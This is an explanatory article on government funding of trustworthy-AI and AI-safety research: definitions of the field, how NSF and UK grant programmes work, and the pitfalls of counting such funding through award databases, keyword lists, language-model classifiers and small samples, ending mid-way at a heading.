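# Public funding of AI trustworthiness and safety research: amounts, topics, results and allocation

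## What is public funding of AI trustworthiness and safety research?

Public funding of AI trustworthiness and safety research is money that governments pay to researchers, mostly at universities, for work on making AI systems reliable, secure, understandable, private and fair, and keeping them under human control. It also covers research on detecting images, sound and text fabricated with AI. In its 2019 Recommendation on AI, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, called on governments to consider long-term public investment in research leading to trustworthy AI. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* notes that no comprehensive method exists for tracking AI research money across countries. In the United States, one of the main funders is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly supports university research and funds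 AI research chiefly through its computing directorate, CISE.

### Trustworthy AI and its branches

Funders use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term, and the usual American definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job correctly and consistently. It is safe, it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps, and the people behind it are accountable for it and open about how it works. Users can understand its outputs, it protects their privacy, and it is fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the base for the rest, because a system that gives wrong answers is not trustworthy even if it is open about how it works. The characteristics can also conflict. Protecting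 privacy when data are scarce can reduce accuracy, and a designer may have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that people can interpret. NIST is revising the framework.

NIST's seven properties of trustworthy AI do not map neatly onto fields of research. *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NSF grants, reduced them to four areas: robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy.

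Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. A vision model trained on images of roads in clear weather may fail in fog, and may still report high confidence. An NSF-funded project at the University of Wisconsin-Madison is developing learning algorithms that detect when incoming data fall outside the normal range.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. *Formalizing Human-Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a project at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey that tries to quantify interpretability by measuring how hard a person must think to hold the simplest mental model that accounts for a system's behaviour. The researchers plan to check the measure against the judgments of human participants, then train systems that score well on it.

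Fairness research aims to keep AI systems from reproducing or worsening the biases in their training data. NYU's *NSF Amazon Fairness in AI award* (2021) announced $1 million for tools to help public bodies make fair decisions in housing, criminal justice and health. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities cannot use it.

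Privacy research aims to protect the personal data that developers use to train models. One threat is membership inference, in which an outsider works out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a typical project would produce an algorithm that lets a model learn the desired behaviour without using private data.

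Detection research studies how to recognise AI-generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text. For example, the Semantic Forensics programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for software that looks for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings in a generated portrait. NIST's list has no separate entry for detection research, probably because this research deals with what people do with a system's output rather than with a property of the system. The federation's four areas also leave it out.

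Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs a grant programme for it. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives Scientist AI as one example, a design from LawZero, the non-profit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make deception and hidden agendas less likely.

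Projects often span several of these areas, and a programme's name does not reliably show what it funds. The fairness programme that NSF ran with Amazon included among its 2022 awards an interpretable system for the care of critically ill patients. Another NSF-funded team, from UCLA and Illinois, promises in a single summary to reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and align AI with human values.

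### What people mean by "safety"

"Safety" has the least settled meaning of these words. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania held a workshop for NSF safety grant holders and other researchers. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), acknowledges that there is no single concise definition. Some participants used the word to mean that a system never enters a bad state, such as a car exceeding the speed limit. Others meant that it withstands attackers, or that the people who interact with it can understand its behaviour and limits.

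*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025), from a project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina, describes a control system for autonomous vehicles and similar machines. A machine-learning controller drives while conditions allow, because it performs better. When the machine is about to cross a safety boundary, the system switches to a fallback in which engineers have much higher assurance. Passengers get the performance of the learned controller without having to trust it in an emergency. Tucker, writing for the Illinois mechanical engineering department, names space exploration, health care and power infrastructure as other areas that could benefit.

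This is clearly safety research under NIST's definition, by which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It also fits the definition proposed in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), by which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper observes that many people in the field accept something like this definition in principle but in practice reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper argues that this narrower use is a mistake because it ranks research by its label rather than by how much harm it would prevent.

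In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar view by reviewing published research. They narrowed nearly 2,800 search results to 383 papers and found four clusters of work. One of these, the safe control of agents under constraints in uncertain surroundings, closely resembles the Illinois project. However, they searched mainly peer-reviewed literature for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. Their review is good evidence that engineers use the word "safety" broadly, but it cannot show that funders should.

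The narrower usage is common on those forums. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. It classes academic work on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as "safety-adjacent". On this view, a controller that keeps a self-driving car on the road does little to reduce the risk from a future AI system that pursues its own goals.

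Much of the disagreement is about whether the methods can carry over to generative AI. *Human–AI Safety* (2024) argues that they can, and proposes combining control theory's safety guarantees with generative AI's general-purpose models. But the Illinois design needs a boundary that someone can write down and a fallback that works. For a car, the boundary is a distance to the nearest obstacle and the fallback is the brakes. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that safety is less well defined for a chatbot and varies with context. It is also not obvious what a chatbot should hand control to.

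The Illinois award belongs to an NSF programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, most of whose grantees come from control theory, formal methods (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and the engineering of computer-controlled machines. A broad definition would include the whole programme in any funding total, while a strict one could exclude much of it.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This fits the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), which limits safety to *unintended* harm, but the Federation of American Scientists classifies defences against adversarial inputs under "robustness/safety". NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. A commenter on *$20 million in NSF grants for safety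 research*, another LessWrong post, doubted that this rule would keep out work that makes AI systems more powerful more than it makes them safer, such as insights into how a model works that developers could use to improve it. The comment addresses the wording of the rule and is not evidence of what NSF later funded.

### How the money reaches researchers

The basic unit of public funding is the investigator grant, in which a researcher, called the principal investigator, proposes a project and their university receives money to carry it out. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for projects that included experiments on an actual system.

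Large centres bring many researchers together to work on one theme for longer. NSF funds a series of AI institutes, and one batch of seven included an institute for trustworthy AI. Defence contracts start from the agency's needs. DARPA, for instance, sets a technical goal, hires teams from universities and companies to reach it, and can drop some of them between phases.

Some government institutes that do their own research also give grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, awards in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can add computing time and advice from its alignment staff. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 projects, at most 7.5 per cent of applications.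 When it announced the winners, the institute expected to open another round in summer 2026, but it later said a similar programme that year was unlikely.

The Alignment Project is also jointly funded. Its funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, foundations, and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. NSF has co-funded research on fairness with Amazon, and research on safe systems with two American philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures.

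Joint public and private funding makes NSF's award figures harder to interpret. The budgets listed for the fairness awards cover only NSF's part, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so they understate what the projects received. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to safety researchers, so NSF's award totals for that programme probably include some philanthropic money.

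### One grant from call to final report

NSF posted the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads one of the resulting projects, *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers, lists it as award 2416835, running from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2027, so the team probably applied for the January deadline. The team builds software that generates realistic traffic scenarios, finds the ones that cause collisions, works out which part of a self-driving system is at fault, and repairs it.

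Applicants had 15 pages, in which they had to describe the learning components, say in plain language what safety meant for the system and why it mattered, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how they would test that claim. NSF returned proposals without review if a required section was missing.

A program officer, the NSF scientist in charge of the call, then sends each complete proposal to experts, usually three to ten from outside the agency. They judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its likely benefit to society. In this programme they also judge the four required sections. The experts advise the program officer, who makes a recommendation to a division director, ideally within six months of the deadline. After a financial check, a grants officer, the only person who can commit NSF's money, issues the award. In this programme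 the philanthropic partners could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions.

NSF planned these awards as standard grants, so it commits the full sum up front and the university draws on it as costs arise. The award database shows one amount and a start date, but the laboratory spends the money over three or four years, so a jump in awards in one year does not mean that research activity jumped that year.

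The investigator must submit a progress report to NSF at least 90 days before the end of each budget period. Within 120 days after the grant expires, or by late January 2028 for Zhang's project, the investigator must also submit a final report and a short account of the outcomes for the public. If reports are missing, NSF holds up further payments and any pending proposals from the same investigators. NSF posts the public account exactly as the investigator submits it, without a reviewer's assessment.

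### Why governments pay, and why they might not need to

The economic argument for public funding is that safety research is a public good. If a laboratory publishes a better way to detect unfamiliar inputs, every developer can use it, including competitors of whoever funded the work. A company that captures only part of the benefit will tend to spend less on the research than it is worth to everyone combined. Companies also tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians in the case of a carmaker.

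*Science of Safe AI* argues that safety is a good subject for government-funded academic research because its value is hard to turn into revenue and industry gives it less priority. The Federation of American Scientists says more cautiously that industry "may" have too little incentive to pursue many of these lines of research. Neither supports the claim with figures on what companies spend on safety, and many of the workshop's participants were academics who depend on such grants.

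AI companies have strong reasons to make their products reliable even without public funding. A bank will not knowingly buy a model that leaks customer records, and few people will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions. Commercial motives have already produced research that counts as safety work. For example, OpenAI further developed a method for training language models to follow instructions using human feedback, and built it into the products it sells. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include this method among the influential contributions they picked by citation count.

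Companies also put money into outside research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. When NSF announced fairness awards with Amazon, Amazon vice president Prem Natarajan said the subject was growing in importance as AI spread through daily life. Such payments show that companies care about the results, but not that they would fund enough research by themselves. A firm that saw the research as a shared good and did not want to fund it alone would also be likely to pool money with a government.

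A public grant may replace work that a company would have done anyway if the research addresses failures that customers notice and blame on the seller. This is much less likely for research on bias against people who never chose the product, such as tenants whom a housing authority's software screens, or on methods that would let outsiders test a company's claims about its own models.

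## How is the money counted, and how wrong can a count be?

Most of what outsiders know about which projects governments fund comes from award databases, the public records that funders keep of their grants. A typical record gives a title, an abstract, an amount, dates and a recipient. Funders seldom label a record as AI research, and even more rarely as research on trustworthy AI. Anyone adding up the funding must therefore decide which awards to count, and different methods can give very different totals.

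### What the databases hold and omit

| Database | What it holds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search | NSF's awards, with abstract, amount so far, dates and investigators | Full proposals, rejected applications, other agencies' grants |
| USAspending | Grants and contracts from across the US federal government | Detailed descriptions, classified contracts |
| Gateway to Research | Grants from the UK's research councils and its innovation agency, Innovate UK | Most grants that government departments make directly, universities' core funding |
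| CORDIS | Projects under the EU's research programmes, with partners and costs | The member states' own programmes |
| KAKEN | Japan's Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research, with yearly budgets and keywords | Other Japanese funders, such as the medical research agency |
| Dimensions | A commercial collection of many funders' records, with added labels for research fields | Whatever the original funder did not publish |

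USAspending has the widest coverage of the American sources because the law requires agencies to make their grant spending searchable on one site, but its descriptions are often too short to show what a grant paid for. For example, the US housing department gave local housing officials money to reduce crime, and some of them bought cameras and used facial recognition to track tenants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) found no mention of the cameras or facial recognition in the department's spending records.

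Bateyko and Levy also measured how much information is lost between a funding call and the records that follow it. They collected 40,514 notices in which civilian federal agencies invited grant applications between 2009 and 2024, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only 68 of the 407 (17 per cent) had any of the same AI terms in their short summaries on Grants.gov, the government's website for such notices. For 2024, they also searched USAspending for the grant programmes behind these notices, and found AI terms in the spending records of 36 of the 55 programmes. Some of the other 19 may have funded no AI. Clerical errors also make it hard to match a notice to its spending, since several notices can share one programme number.

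Their collection also has gaps. Agencies do not have to upload the full notice to Grants.gov, and many post only a link. NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, are missing, probably because they run their own sites. The 407 notices therefore show how agencies write about AI, but they cannot be used to calculate total funding for AI research.

A search of Gateway to Research may miss the UK AI Security Institute's alignment grants because the institute is part of a government department, not the research councils.

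In Japan the main obstacle is language. KAKEN (2025) lists a project on language technology for searching Japanese academic papers. This is plainly AI research, but the keywords and summary are in Japanese, so a search of those fields for "natural language processing" misses it. An English search does find another KAKEN record that has "Artificial Intelligence" as a keyword, although that project compares Japanese and European security policy.

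Dimensions saves users from searching each funder's site separately, but it has errors of its own. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) used it to study US government grants in *Spurring Science*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The data listed 64 supposedly federal agencies, but several were duplicates or branches of the same agency, and a few were state bodies, such as the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. Some grants listed only "Department of Defense" as their funder, although the department itself does not award competitive grants. After cleaning the list, Schoeberl and Dohmen had 235,692 grants from 45 agencies. They read a random sample of 200 records and judged the data reliable enough for their purpose, but they published no error rate for the AI label. Bateyko and Levy add that commercial collections mostly seem to draw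 on the same incomplete federal records, and that subscription fees make the results hard for others to reproduce.

### How the OECD built its list of terms

The OECD's Fundstat project is the most ambitious attempt to count AI research money across countries. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021), Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues tested it on 13 funding streams from eight countries and the EU. They searched for AI projects by keyword and used a partly automatic procedure to choose the keywords, which is the difficult part of any such search.

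They began with two existing lists of AI terms, one from the subject headings that NIH uses to index medical literature and one from an earlier research paper. They then used a standard program called word2vec to turn each term into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The program is trained on large amounts of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the words have little in common.

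Next they made vectors for the words in a set of AI journals. A word whose vector was close to those of the starting terms became a candidate for the list. They removed candidates that were too ambiguous, then repeated the search and the pruning on the text of the funding databases. This second round matters because grant applicants do not always write the way journal authors do.

Finally, they divided the list into core and ambiguous terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", almost always refer to AI. An ambiguous term, such as "neural network", may refer to a computer program or part of a brain. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or two ambiguous ones. This rule excludes a study of nerve cells that mentions neural networks once. But if "pattern recognition" were also on the ambiguous list, a study of how the brain recognises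 faces could contain both terms and be counted by mistake.

A word list can be used to count projects even when a funder's records are confidential. The OECD can send the funder a script to run on its own computers, and the funder returns only the number of matching projects.

The 13 streams together spent $207 million on AI-related projects in 2001 and almost $3.6 billion in 2019, a seventeen-fold increase. Part of that increase arises because some funders' records do not cover the whole period, so the total rises when a new database enters the series, even if nobody spends more. Without the four streams with the shortest records, one each from Canada, Spain, Japan and the Netherlands, spending rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. This second comparison covers fewer years, but annual growth was similar, at about 17 per cent in the full series and about 15 per cent in the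 consistent one. The OECD says the seventeen-fold figure overstates growth only slightly.

A change in vocabulary could inflate both series. If researchers who used to write "statistical modelling" now write "machine learning" for similar work, a count based on a fixed list of terms will rise. The OECD's figures do not separate this effect from new research.

The OECD's total is also for AI as a whole. Its definition covers projects that develop AI and projects that use existing AI tools to do something new in another field, such as medicine. A hospital project that trains a model to find tumours therefore counts whether or not anyone studies how the model fails. The researchers sorted the projects into 21 topics under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and a mixed group that includes education and social impact. None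 of the themes corresponds to safety or trustworthiness.

Building a similar list for trustworthy AI would be harder because "robust", "safe", "fair" and "private" are ordinary words, whereas "machine learning" rarely means anything else. Researchers in every field describe their results as robust, for example. An alternative is to train a program on examples. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) trained one on researchers' own judgments of how their work served the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applied it to the Fundstat records. The same approach could work for AI safety if enough researchers labelled their projects, but they would first have to agree on what "safety" covers.

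### Keywords, human readers and language models

Two measures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of relevant awards that it finds, and precision is the share of found awards that are relevant. If both are known, an analyst can correct the raw count:

estimated number of relevant awards = awards found × precision ÷ recall

Bateyko and Levy ran a simple keyword search using 13 terms from federal guidance on AI, which matched 633 notices. After reading the matches, they kept 407, so the search's precision was about 64 per cent. Many of the rejected notices mentioned AI only in a standard appendix or in a description of a third party's work. Recall is harder to measure, because it requires reading notices that the search did not find. The list omits "neural network", "big data" and "large language model", though Bateyko and Levy observed that "large language model" usually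 appears near a more general term that is on the list.

Human readers can follow meaning and need no fixed list, but they are slow, so they usually read only a sample. They also disagree over borderline cases, such as whether the University of Illinois vehicle controller counts as AI safety research or control engineering. Having two people sort the same awards separately shows how often they disagree, but not which of them is right.

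Language models can apply a written definition to every record. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used one to classify 58,746 NIH projects from the 2025 fiscal year. They argued that keywords would fail because medical abstracts often mix AI terms with ordinary statistical ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each project's title, abstract and index terms, and instructed it to classify a project as AI only if AI had a substantive role. It selected 9,363 projects, or 15.9 per cent. In a second pass, the model sorted these projects by purpose, disease and type of data.

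People still need to check the model's output, as the second pass shows. The model put 41.5 per cent of the AI projects under "Other" for disease area. After the researchers revised the rules and sorted the projects again, this fell to 17.7 per cent, and subjects such as chronic pain and autism became visible. The paper reports no precision or recall for the original yes-or-no decision, so readers cannot tell how far 15.9 per cent might be from an expert panel's figure. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes but would still need the same check.

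Schoeberl and Dohmen had found that AI accounted for only 2 per cent of NIH grants starting between 2017 and May 2023. Some of the gap between 2 and 15.9 per cent may reflect real growth, but most of it probably comes from how each study defined an AI grant. The lower figure is closer to the share of NIH grants that are about AI, and the higher one to the share that use it. Schoeberl and Dohmen used the Dimensions label for a research field called "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". A cancer project that uses machine learning to predict who will respond to a drug may well fall under oncology instead, but it would count as AI under Nananukul and Kejriwal's prompt.

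The choice of method matters less for NSF, where much of the AI research is in computer science. Schoeberl and Dohmen put AI at 13 per cent of NSF's grants, and the OECD put it at 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's research funding in 2019.

The choice of definition also changes the estimated share of AI awards that go to trustworthiness research. Suppose a funder has made 200 such awards. They are 10 per cent of its AI awards under a narrow definition that counts 2,000, but only about 2 per cent under a broad one that counts 9,400. A critic of the funder could correctly quote the lower figure, and a defender the higher one.

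Automatic sorting can also overcount a rare category, even when its error rate is low. In a hypothetical database of 10,000 awards, 200 concern trustworthy AI. A language model finds 180 of them, a recall of 90 per cent, and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other 9,800, which is 196 awards. It therefore counts 376 awards, nearly twice the true number, and fewer than half of them are relevant. Checking a few hundred of the model's acceptances and rejections by hand would give the precision and recall needed to correct the count.

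### How far off a sample can be

Suppose an analyst reads 100 awards drawn at random from a computing funder. Sixty concern AI, and seven of those concern trustworthiness. Awards concerning trustworthiness therefore make up 7 ÷ 60, or about 12 per cent, of the AI awards in the sample.

A different random hundred might have contained four such awards, or eleven. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the analyst repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. For small counts, statisticians often use a formula devised by Edwin Wilson. Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of AI awards in the sample and *z* is 1.96:

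(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 7/60 and *n* = 60, the interval for the share runs from about 6 to 22 per cent. It extends further above the 12 per cent estimate than below it because the share cannot be negative. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its overview page, *Super Intelligence*. If the sample came from that spending and all awards were the same size, the part spent on trustworthiness could be between about $40 million and $155 million a year.

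Reading four times as many awards would only halve the width of the interval. If 400 awards showed the same proportions, with 240 on AI and 28 of those on trustworthiness, the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 16 per cent.

The interval also assumes that the analyst classified every award correctly. If three of the seven awards counted and three of those rejected were borderline, a stricter reader would count four and a more generous one ten. The estimate would range from 7 to 17 per cent before allowing for sampling error.

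A count of dollars can be much less stable than a count of awards. Suppose 59 of the 60 AI awards are worth $500,000 each, and the last is a $20 million research centre. The seven awards relevant to trustworthiness receive 46 per cent of the money if the centre is one of them, and 7 per cent if it is not. Most random samples would not include the centre, so a better design is to read every large award in the database and sample only the small ones.

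Counting projects and counting dollars give closer results when awards are of similar size. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that AI projects at NIH received $675,129 on average, while other NIH projects received $595,135. AI projects made up 15.9 per cent of all projects and received 17.7 per cent of the money, a share calculated by multiplying each average by the number of projects.

### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

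Reading every award in a database would eliminate sampling error, but the records themselves can still mislead.

Counts commonly go wrong in how they assign money to years. Dimensions assigns the whole value of a grant to its first year, and Schoeberl and Dohmen did the same. KAKEN lists planned budgets for each year, which makes the effect visible. The Japanese project on searching academic papers is due to receive ¥18.85 million over four fiscal years, including ¥6.24 million in 2025. Assigning it all to 2025 would triple that year's figure and leave nothing for the next three. Across thousands of grants these distortions partly cancel out, but in a small field they may not. NSF also funds some awards in yearly instalments, and Award Search shows only the amount committed so far, so recent awards of this kind look smaller than they will become.

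Joint projects can be counted more than once. When several universities apply to NSF together, each can receive its own award with the same title and almost the same abstract, so three records may describe one project. Adding all three gives the correct dollar total but overcounts the projects. Deleting records with matching titles leaves two of the three awards out of the total. CORDIS instead has one record per project and a separate list of partners. An analyst who joins the project list to the partner list and then adds up the project totals will count a €4 million project with eight partners as €32 million.

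Many projects also have more than one aim. If a quarter of a $1 million award goes to testing robustness, an analyst can count the whole award, a quarter of it or none, and the public record seldom shows how the money is divided. Counting funding for AI in general raises a similar problem. Of the 407 notices Bateyko and Levy studied, 124 treated AI as a subject of research, 60 called for an AI tool as a main result, 108 funded education or training, and six promoted partnerships with business. The other 109 only suggested AI as one way to reach some other goal.

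Applicants write abstracts to win funding as well as to describe their research, so they choose words that fit what the call asks for. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme required every applicant to explain what safety meant for their system, so the word is likely to appear in almost every abstract, regardless of how much of the work concerns safety. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier research that found an association between promotional language in applications and funding success. When a funder starts asking for trustworthy AI, its trustworthy AI total may rise partly because applicants describe the same research differently. The final papers are better evidence of what a project did, but they appear years later.

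Finally, these counts miss some of the money. Schoeberl and Dohmen studied only competitive grants, but DARPA pays for much of its research through contracts. Bateyko and Levy excluded defence and intelligence agencies. Award databases also don't normally include work by a government's own staff, such as the researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

Governments can avoid some of these gaps by asking agencies to add up their own budgets. The trade news site ExecutiveGov describes a federal progress report for 2020 to 2024 that lists a request of $3.1 billion for AI research, including $1.9 billion for "Core AI". Such a figure can include contracts and in-house work. But the amount requested may differ from the amount spent, and outsiders cannot check which projects each agency included. The division into core and other AI also doesn't show how much was for safety.

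### When the government renames the field

Counts over time also depend on consistent wording. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, could disrupt counts of American funding because it directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley, the order applies to new documents and does not change existing grants, contracts or laws. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Wiley expects agencies to adopt it in their calls for proposals.

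An award from August 2026 may therefore say "AI" while a nearly identical one from 2027 says "SI". Suppose a keyword search normally finds 1,000 new awards a year, and 300 of them contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI" but no technical term such as "machine learning". If half of those 300 switch to the new wording, the search finds only 850. The series then shows a 15 per cent cut, even though the agency is funding the same research.

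It is still unclear how many abstracts will change, because the order binds agencies but researchers usually draft the abstracts. Usage is mixed so far. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but that half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed still used the term "AI". NSF has renamed its AI overview page, but the page's "Find funding in SI" link still runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

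Adding the new words to the search introduces different errors. "SI" also stands for the international system of units, and a search that ignores capital letters will return research on silicon (Si). "Superintelligence" is a greater problem for anyone counting safety research. Before the order, it usually meant a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and some alignment researchers study how people could keep control of one. An analyst who used the word to find that research would now also collect work on crop-disease detectors and traffic models, and might wrongly report a surge of interest in catastrophic risk.

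The legal definition of AI could also change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one. If Congress adopted a definition with a different scope, agencies' budget totals from before and after the change would not cover the same research.

Analysts can reduce errors in keyword counts by searching every year of data for both the old and new terms and reading a sample of the additional matches. They can also keep a separate series based only on technical terms that the order does not affect, such as "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning". If that series holds steady while the count for "artificial intelligence" falls, the change of name is the most likely explanation. A language model that classifies text by meaning should be more accurate than a word list, if its instructions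 explain both uses of "super intelligence".

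## How much of the US National Science Foundation's AI money goes to trustworthiness?

The best available estimate is 10 to 15 per cent, but it covers only NSF's computing directorate, CISE, from 2018 to 2022. NSF publishes no figure, so the Federation of American Scientists read a sample of awards to make this estimate for *Trust Issues*.

NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists $342 million of planned AI spending by CISE in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. If the share going mainly to trustworthiness had not changed since 2022, it came to between $34 million and $51 million.

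The federation did not sample the further $293 million that NSF's other directorates planned to spend on AI. If none of that money went to trustworthiness, the share for NSF as a whole would be 5 to 8 per cent. The actual share is probably higher, because engineers also study how to control machines safely, but only somewhat, because biologists and chemists mostly want AI as a tool.

### How the federation made its estimate

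The federation searched NSF's database for CISE awards that matched any of nine terms: "AI", "artificial intelligence", "ML", "machine learning", "computer vision", "NLP", "natural language processing", "RL" and "reinforcement learning". The search returned about 1,000 awards a year. Many had little to do with AI, because the federation preferred to discard irrelevant awards later rather than miss relevant ones. It drew 100 at random from each year, 500 in all, and sorted them by hand using their titles and abstracts.

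Each award was assigned a primary purpose, and some were assigned a second or third. The options were robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy, "capabilities" (making AI systems more competent), applying existing AI to another field, and "other" for awards that were not about AI. The first four make up trustworthy AI, and the estimate of 10 to 15 per cent counts only money for awards with one of them as the primary purpose. Including awards with trustworthiness as a secondary purpose raises the five-year figure to about 18 per cent, which is closer to an upper limit because it counts the whole budget of projects that were only partly about trustworthiness.

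Some of the sorting rules lower the main estimate. A new method that performs better on a standard test and is also easier to interpret is classified as primarily capabilities research. University computing clusters also count as capabilities, although safety researchers may use them too. The search terms leave out "deep learning" and "neural network", so they could have missed some relevant work. The federation believed it had found nearly all of CISE's AI awards, but it did not report a test of this.

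Robustness received the most money of the four areas, about 6 per cent of CISE's AI funding. Interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each, and none of the three showed a clear trend. Privacy's share rose from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent according to the study's summary, but from under 1 per cent in 2018 to over 6 per cent in 2022 according to its main text. The federation dates the rise to around 2020 and could not explain it.

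The increase in privacy funding may be smaller than either version suggests. Even if all 100 awards sampled for 2022 had been about AI, 6 per cent of the money would amount to six awards of average size, or a single large one. The total for trustworthiness showed no trend, so if privacy gained five percentage points, the other areas should have lost about as much between them. Yet the study found no decline in any of them. Sampling error is the most likely reason for this inconsistency.

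For the same reason, the study cannot show whether official strategy changed what NSF funded. The government called for trustworthy systems in both its 2016 and 2019 AI research plans, but an increase from, say, 10 to 13 per cent over the following years would have been too small to detect in samples of this size. The five-year average is more reliable than any change between years.

The study also predates most work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The last year it covers ended on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A repeat would need new search terms. For example, one later NSF award is titled "Monitoring, Improving, and Certifying Safe Foundation Models", which contains none of the nine original terms.

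### Should NSF reserve money for trustworthiness?

The federation estimated that NSF spends around $20 million a year on dedicated trustworthiness programmes, out of nearly $800 million for AI. It recommended that NSF create more of these programmes, focused on specific problems, and fund them enough to make them a significant part of its AI budget. It also suggested that NSF publish a letter inviting proposals on trustworthy AI or asking the public for new research directions.

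Other recommendations would affect every AI researcher who applies to NSF. NSF could require applicants to explain how their project contributes to trustworthy AI, and reviewers could favour projects with potential benefits. NSF could also encourage or require researchers to follow NIST's risk management framework. Across all its recommendations, the federation wanted particular attention paid to large general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

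The study measures how NSF divided its money, but not whether a further million dollars would achieve more in robustness research than in, say, computer vision. It therefore does not show that 10 to 15 per cent is too little. The case for a larger share depends on the argument that companies will neglect this research.

Earmarking, or reserving money for a topic in advance, also has drawbacks. NSF may fund a weak safety proposal and reject a better one on another subject, whereas in an open competition reviewers can choose the strongest proposals from the whole field. NSF must also define the topic of a dedicated call before anyone applies, and the definition may exclude useful work. The call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for example, left out defences against attackers.

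A compulsory statement on trustworthiness would avoid the problem of a fixed budget, but it would reward applicants for describing their work in the right words. Every applicant would have to write an extra paragraph, and reviewers would have to distinguish real safety research from ordinary research that had merely added one.

The best argument for a dedicated programme may be that it brings together people who would not otherwise collaborate. *Science of Safe AI* names four groups whose ideas the subject needs: researchers who study how people interact with AI, machine learning theorists, builders of large models, and specialists in mathematical proof. An ordinary review panel from one of these fields may undervalue a project that combines several. This argument supports a programme that creates new teams much more than one that funds people who would have won an ordinary grant for the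 same work.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

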